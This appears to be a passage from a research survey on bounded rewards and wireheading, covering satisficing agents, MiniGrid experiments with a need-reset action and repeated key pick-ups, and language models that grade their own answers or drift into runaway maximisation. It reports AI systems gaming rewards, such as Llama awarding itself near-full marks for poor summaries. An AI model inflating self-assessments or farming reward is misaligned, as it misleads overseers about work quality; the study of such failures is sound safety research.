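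If no option is good enough, the agent keeps searching. With S = 0.95, both scores are negative, and an option's shortfall is penalized more heavily the more often the agent has tried it, so the agent keeps returning to the one it has tried less. If the averages stay at 0.7 and 0.9, it keeps choosing A about one time in six indefinitely. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) also reports that exploration doesn't settle when the satisfaction level is too high, and examines adjusting the level from experience. A designer who demands a 99.9999% chance of a correct box could bring back endless checking in this way.

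*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes a planning algorithm for more complex tasks. The designer specifies a set of acceptable expected totals, and the agent uses performance and safety criteria to choose among the policies whose expected total falls in that set. In the paperclip example, the designer might accept any probability of success between 0.985 and 0.995. Delivering the box without a recount gives a probability within this range, and ten recounts would raise it above the range. If the other criterion is to use few resources, the agent delivers the box without recounting.

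The algorithm needs criteria for choosing among acceptable policies, because an agent that aims only for "enough" has no reason to avoid extreme ways of getting it. The algorithm also calculates its policy from a model of the environment, so its guarantees don't carry over to a network trained by reinforcement learning on a bounded reward.

### Standard learners with bounded needs

The safety argument describes what behaviour the reward favours, but training may not produce an agent that behaves that way. Pihlakas tested this in grid worlds with a 5×5 area of open floor, using three common algorithms: PPO, DQN (a neural-network version of Q-learning) and A2C (which, like PPO, trains a policy and a value estimate together). Pihlakas trained each agent for about a million steps and repeated every test 100 times.

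When the agent could earn reward for unlimited food, DQN scored 19.9, the same as a set of handwritten rules. When the agent also lost points for having too little or too much food, the handwritten rules scored 8.2. If the layout changed between episodes, every learner scored between −92.4 and −90.7, close to the −90.8 of an agent that acted at random. With a fixed layout, the best learner reached −72.9.

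A bounded goal was much harder to learn than an unbounded one in these tests, though better-tuned training might have helped. The average scores don't show whether the agents ate too much or too little, and they can also hide rare failures. Pihlakas reports that DQN sometimes did well in 95% of trials and failed badly in the other 5%.

### An action that resets the needs

Wireheading means interfering with one's own reward channel to obtain reward directly. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested whether capping a need-based reward prevents this, using two MiniGrid tasks. In DoorKey, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it must pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. The reward for success ranges from 0.1 to 1 and is higher for faster solutions.

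The agent also had three needs, which it could observe. Each ranged from 0 to 1, started at 0.5 and grew a little at every step. Seeing a new view lowered the need to explore by 0.1, picking up an object lowered the need to grasp by 1, and opening a door lowered the need to open by 1. In addition to the task reward, the agent received a reward equal to the decrease in its drive, defined as the sum of the squared needs.

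MiniGrid agents have seven actions, including "done", which normally does nothing in these tasks. In half of the main comparison, Metoyer made this action reset all three needs to zero. He trained agents with PPO for 2 million steps, with 20 random seeds per setting, and counted a run as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90% of episodes near the end of training. In some settings, PPO normalised the advantages by rescaling them to a common spread within each small batch.

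| Task and growth of needs per step | Advantages | Solved with reset action | Solved without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 1/160 | normalised | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey, 1/160 | not normalised | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey, 1/40 | normalised | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| DoorKey, 1/40 | not normalised | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor, 1/160 | normalised | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

In total, agents solved DoorKey in 2 of 80 runs with the reset action and 71 of 80 without it.

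### Why solving the task still paid more

The three needs each start at 0.5, so the drive starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. Because the rewards form a telescoping sum, no agent can collect more than 0.75 from its needs in an episode, with or without the reset action. The first press can yield the whole amount. Later presses only recover the reward the agent lost as its needs grew again.

An agent that never solves the task therefore earns at most 0.75. An agent that presses once and then solves a typical DoorKey layout in 17 steps earns 0.75 plus a discounted task reward of about 0.83, minus a small amount for needs that grow on the way. Metoyer checked this on 200 layouts of each task. With the reset action, the best solution he tried on each layout earned at least 1.46 and included one or two presses.

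Without the reset action, solving the task also earned more than the cap, but by a smaller margin when needs grew quickly. At the fastest growth rate in DoorKey, 1/20 per step, the shortest solution earned 0.75 or less on 35 of the 200 layouts. Dropping the key and picking it up once more on the way raised the total above the cap on every layout.

Metoyer did these calculations after the experiments. They assume that the agent can see the whole grid. The trained agents saw only a 7×7 area, so a policy limited to that view might earn less than the calculated solutions.

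### What the agents did

The DoorKey agents with the reset action didn't stand still once their needs were met. They picked up the key in 73% to 92% of episodes but opened the door in only 14% to 17%, and their episodes lasted almost to the time limit. Their policies stayed nearly random, with median entropy between 1.84 and 1.94, compared with 1.95 for choosing all seven actions equally often.

Not all the trained agents pressed the reset action more often than a random agent, which would press it on 14% of steps. They pressed it on 6% or 10% of steps when needs grew slowly, and on 19% or 27% when needs grew faster. When Metoyer ran the trained agents on the 200 layouts, they collected 93% to 96% of the cap but earned less than half as much in total as the best solutions. Satiation is a poor explanation for the low totals, because the agents remained active and most had never learned the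 task. Of the 77 runs that reached the goal at least once but didn't solve the task, only 7 had partly learned to reach it before their success rate fell.

Metoyer suggests an explanation but did not test it. A random agent would press about 91 times in a full DoorKey episode, which would keep its needs low and earn most of the capped need reward without any learning. From the remaining need reward, the agent mostly learns when to press. In normalised batches, these frequent rewards also set the scale for the rare reward at the goal, which might then have too little influence. The results without normalisation can't confirm or rule out this explanation, because PPO with only the task reward also failed all 20 DoorKey runs in that setting.

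With normalisation, agents trained on the task reward alone solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs. Adding the need reward, with needs growing by 1/160 per step, raised this to 20 of 20. When agents also had the reset action, which let them satisfy their needs directly, they solved it in only 1 of 20 runs, fewer than with the task reward alone.

### A price for pressing

Metoyer then charged the agent for each use of the reset action in DoorKey, with normalised advantages and the slower growth rate.

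| Cost per press | Runs solved | Share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |

With a penalty of 0.1 for pressing reset, the agents again solved the task in every run, though they learned more slowly than agents without a reset action. In 7 runs, they still pressed it at least once per episode. Metoyer had predicted that only 3 of 20 runs would solve the task at this penalty. He calculated that in a simplified version of DoorKey, the best policy stops pressing reset when the penalty exceeds about 0.011.

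A random agent's losses may help explain the change. At γ = 0.99, an agent that presses on one step in seven incurs a total discounted penalty of about 1.4 if the penalty per press is 0.1. That is almost twice the reward available from the needs. At 0.01 per press, the total is only about 0.14, so a random policy can still keep most of that reward. Metoyer tested no penalties between 0.01 and 0.1, so the exact point at which the change occurs is unknown.

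### Repeated key pick-ups

Even without a reset action, agents could exploit the needs by dropping the key and picking it up again. Because the need to grasp kept growing back, each pick-up earned some reward. Metoyer calls this farming and counts an agent as a farmer if it repeats rewarded events more than five times per episode without solving the task.

In DoorKey with normalised advantages, farming became more common as needs grew faster. No agents farmed at a growth rate of 1/160, 4 of 20 did at 1/60, 9 of 20 at 1/40 and 18 of 20 at 1/30. In recordings at 1/20, the agents that farmed attempted 137 to 184 pick-ups per episode.

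This behaviour scored poorly, with the 1/20 farmers averaging −0.94 on the 200 test layouts, because repeated pick-ups kept one need low while the other two rose to nearly their maximum. Metoyer suspected that agents fell into the habit before they had found the goal. But when he started agents in the goal room early in training, 10 of 20 still farmed, compared with 9 of 20 without this help.

Farming disappeared in DoorKey when PPO didn't normalise the advantages. In KeyCorridor, agents repeated pick-ups early in training, with a median peak of 28 per episode at the fastest growth rate, but almost all of them later stopped, and every run solved the task. Turning normalisation off isn't a general remedy, since without it PPO couldn't learn DoorKey from the task reward alone.

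### Whether growing needs help exploration

Metoyer found no benefit in DoorKey from needs that keep coming back, although such needs might encourage an agent to hurry or explore. Agents whose needs grew by 1/160 per step first solved the task after a median of about 312,000 steps, compared with 283,000 for agents whose needs never grew back. The advantage of needs over the task reward alone therefore seems to come from the one-time rewards for picking up the key and opening the door.

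Agents with only the need to explore succeeded in 11 of 20 runs at a growth rate of 1/640 and in none at 1/160. Agents with a simple novelty bonus, which reset in each episode and needed no internal state, succeeded in 17 of 20.

### How far Metoyer's results reach

Metoyer used one learning algorithm, mostly with one set of settings, on two small tasks. He did not vary the bonus for randomness, which could matter a lot because the failed policies were almost completely random. The reset action was also unusually easy to find, since it was always available and was one of only seven actions.

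Metoyer recorded his predictions before each round of experiments, and 9 of his 23 hypotheses were not supported. The unsupported hypotheses included a formula for predicting farming and the expectation that farming would spread to KeyCorridor. Outsiders can't verify when he wrote the predictions, because he didn't deposit them with an independent service. A bug left door openings unrewarded in the first episode of each parallel training environment. It doesn't affect the cap, but its effect on learning is unknown.

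### Models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, gave language models more direct control over their reward. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B under three conditions to judge the sentiment of film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. In the first condition, the model graded its own answer between 0 and 1 and received that grade as its reward. In the second, it graded itself but received a reward based on the correct answer or a reference summary. In the third, it received the same reward as in the second without grading itself.

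When Llama's own grades set its reward for summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95 while measured quality was about 0.05. With an external reward and no self-grading, reward and quality were both about 0.20. Self-grades exceeded measured quality by about 0.92 for summaries but only 0.20 for sentiment, where answers are clearly right or wrong. Part of the gap for summaries was ordinary overconfidence, since the grades were about 0.55 too high even when they had no effect on the reward.

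Africa and Ting also prove that if an agent can always obtain the maximum reward of 1 by manipulating the measurement, and honest work earns at most R, which is less than 1, then manipulation earns at least 1 − R more. In Metoyer's tasks, abandoning the task earned less than solving it, whereas a model that awards itself full marks loses no reward by writing a bad summary.

Once every answer gets a grade of 1, the reward is saturated, and the model gains nothing by writing a bad answer instead of a good one. This may be why Mistral could inflate its grades and still get 75% of the arithmetic problems right. The experiments lasted only 500 rounds and used two fairly small models, so they don't show how a larger model would behave, or whether either model would have recovered with longer training.

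### Language models asked to hold a target

A language model can also be given a bounded goal as text, without any training on it. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested this with Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024. At each of 100 steps, the model read its past actions and rewards and chose how much to add to a quantity that also changed at random. It earned 1 point per unit added, but if the quantity was more than 10 units from the target, it lost 10 points for every unit of distance. Each model attempted each task ten times.

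When there was one quantity to manage, both models mostly kept it near the target and added nothing when it was too high. With two independent quantities, they often did well at first, then pushed one far above its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini balanced both for about 40 steps, then kept adding to the second until it was 227 units too high. On the last step it earned 3 points for adding three units and lost 2,270 for the excess. In another run it increased its additions by five units at a time, from 15 to 325, and finished almost 11,000 units above the target.

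A different task had no target but gave diminishing returns. The model could divide ten units per step between two totals. Claude 3.5 Haiku began one run by dividing the units fairly evenly, then put all ten into the first total for the last 90 steps. By the end, another ten units in the first total added about 0.9 points, while ten in the second would have added 6.3. A hint about the need for balance improved performance but did not prevent such failures.

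Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may copy patterns in their own earlier actions. The steady increases of five units fit this explanation. *Notable runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a forum post about the same tests, reports that models usually don't recover once they begin to maximise, which also fits. Alternatively, training may have given the models a general tendency to maximise. Hiding the earlier actions from the models would help separate these explanations, since the current quantities alone provide enough information to choose well.

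The study published examples and raw records but no overall failure rates, so it doesn't establish how common the drift was. *Black box interpretability methodology blueprint* proposes follow-up work with a single measure of over-optimisation, and describes the models as switching to this behaviour only occasionally.
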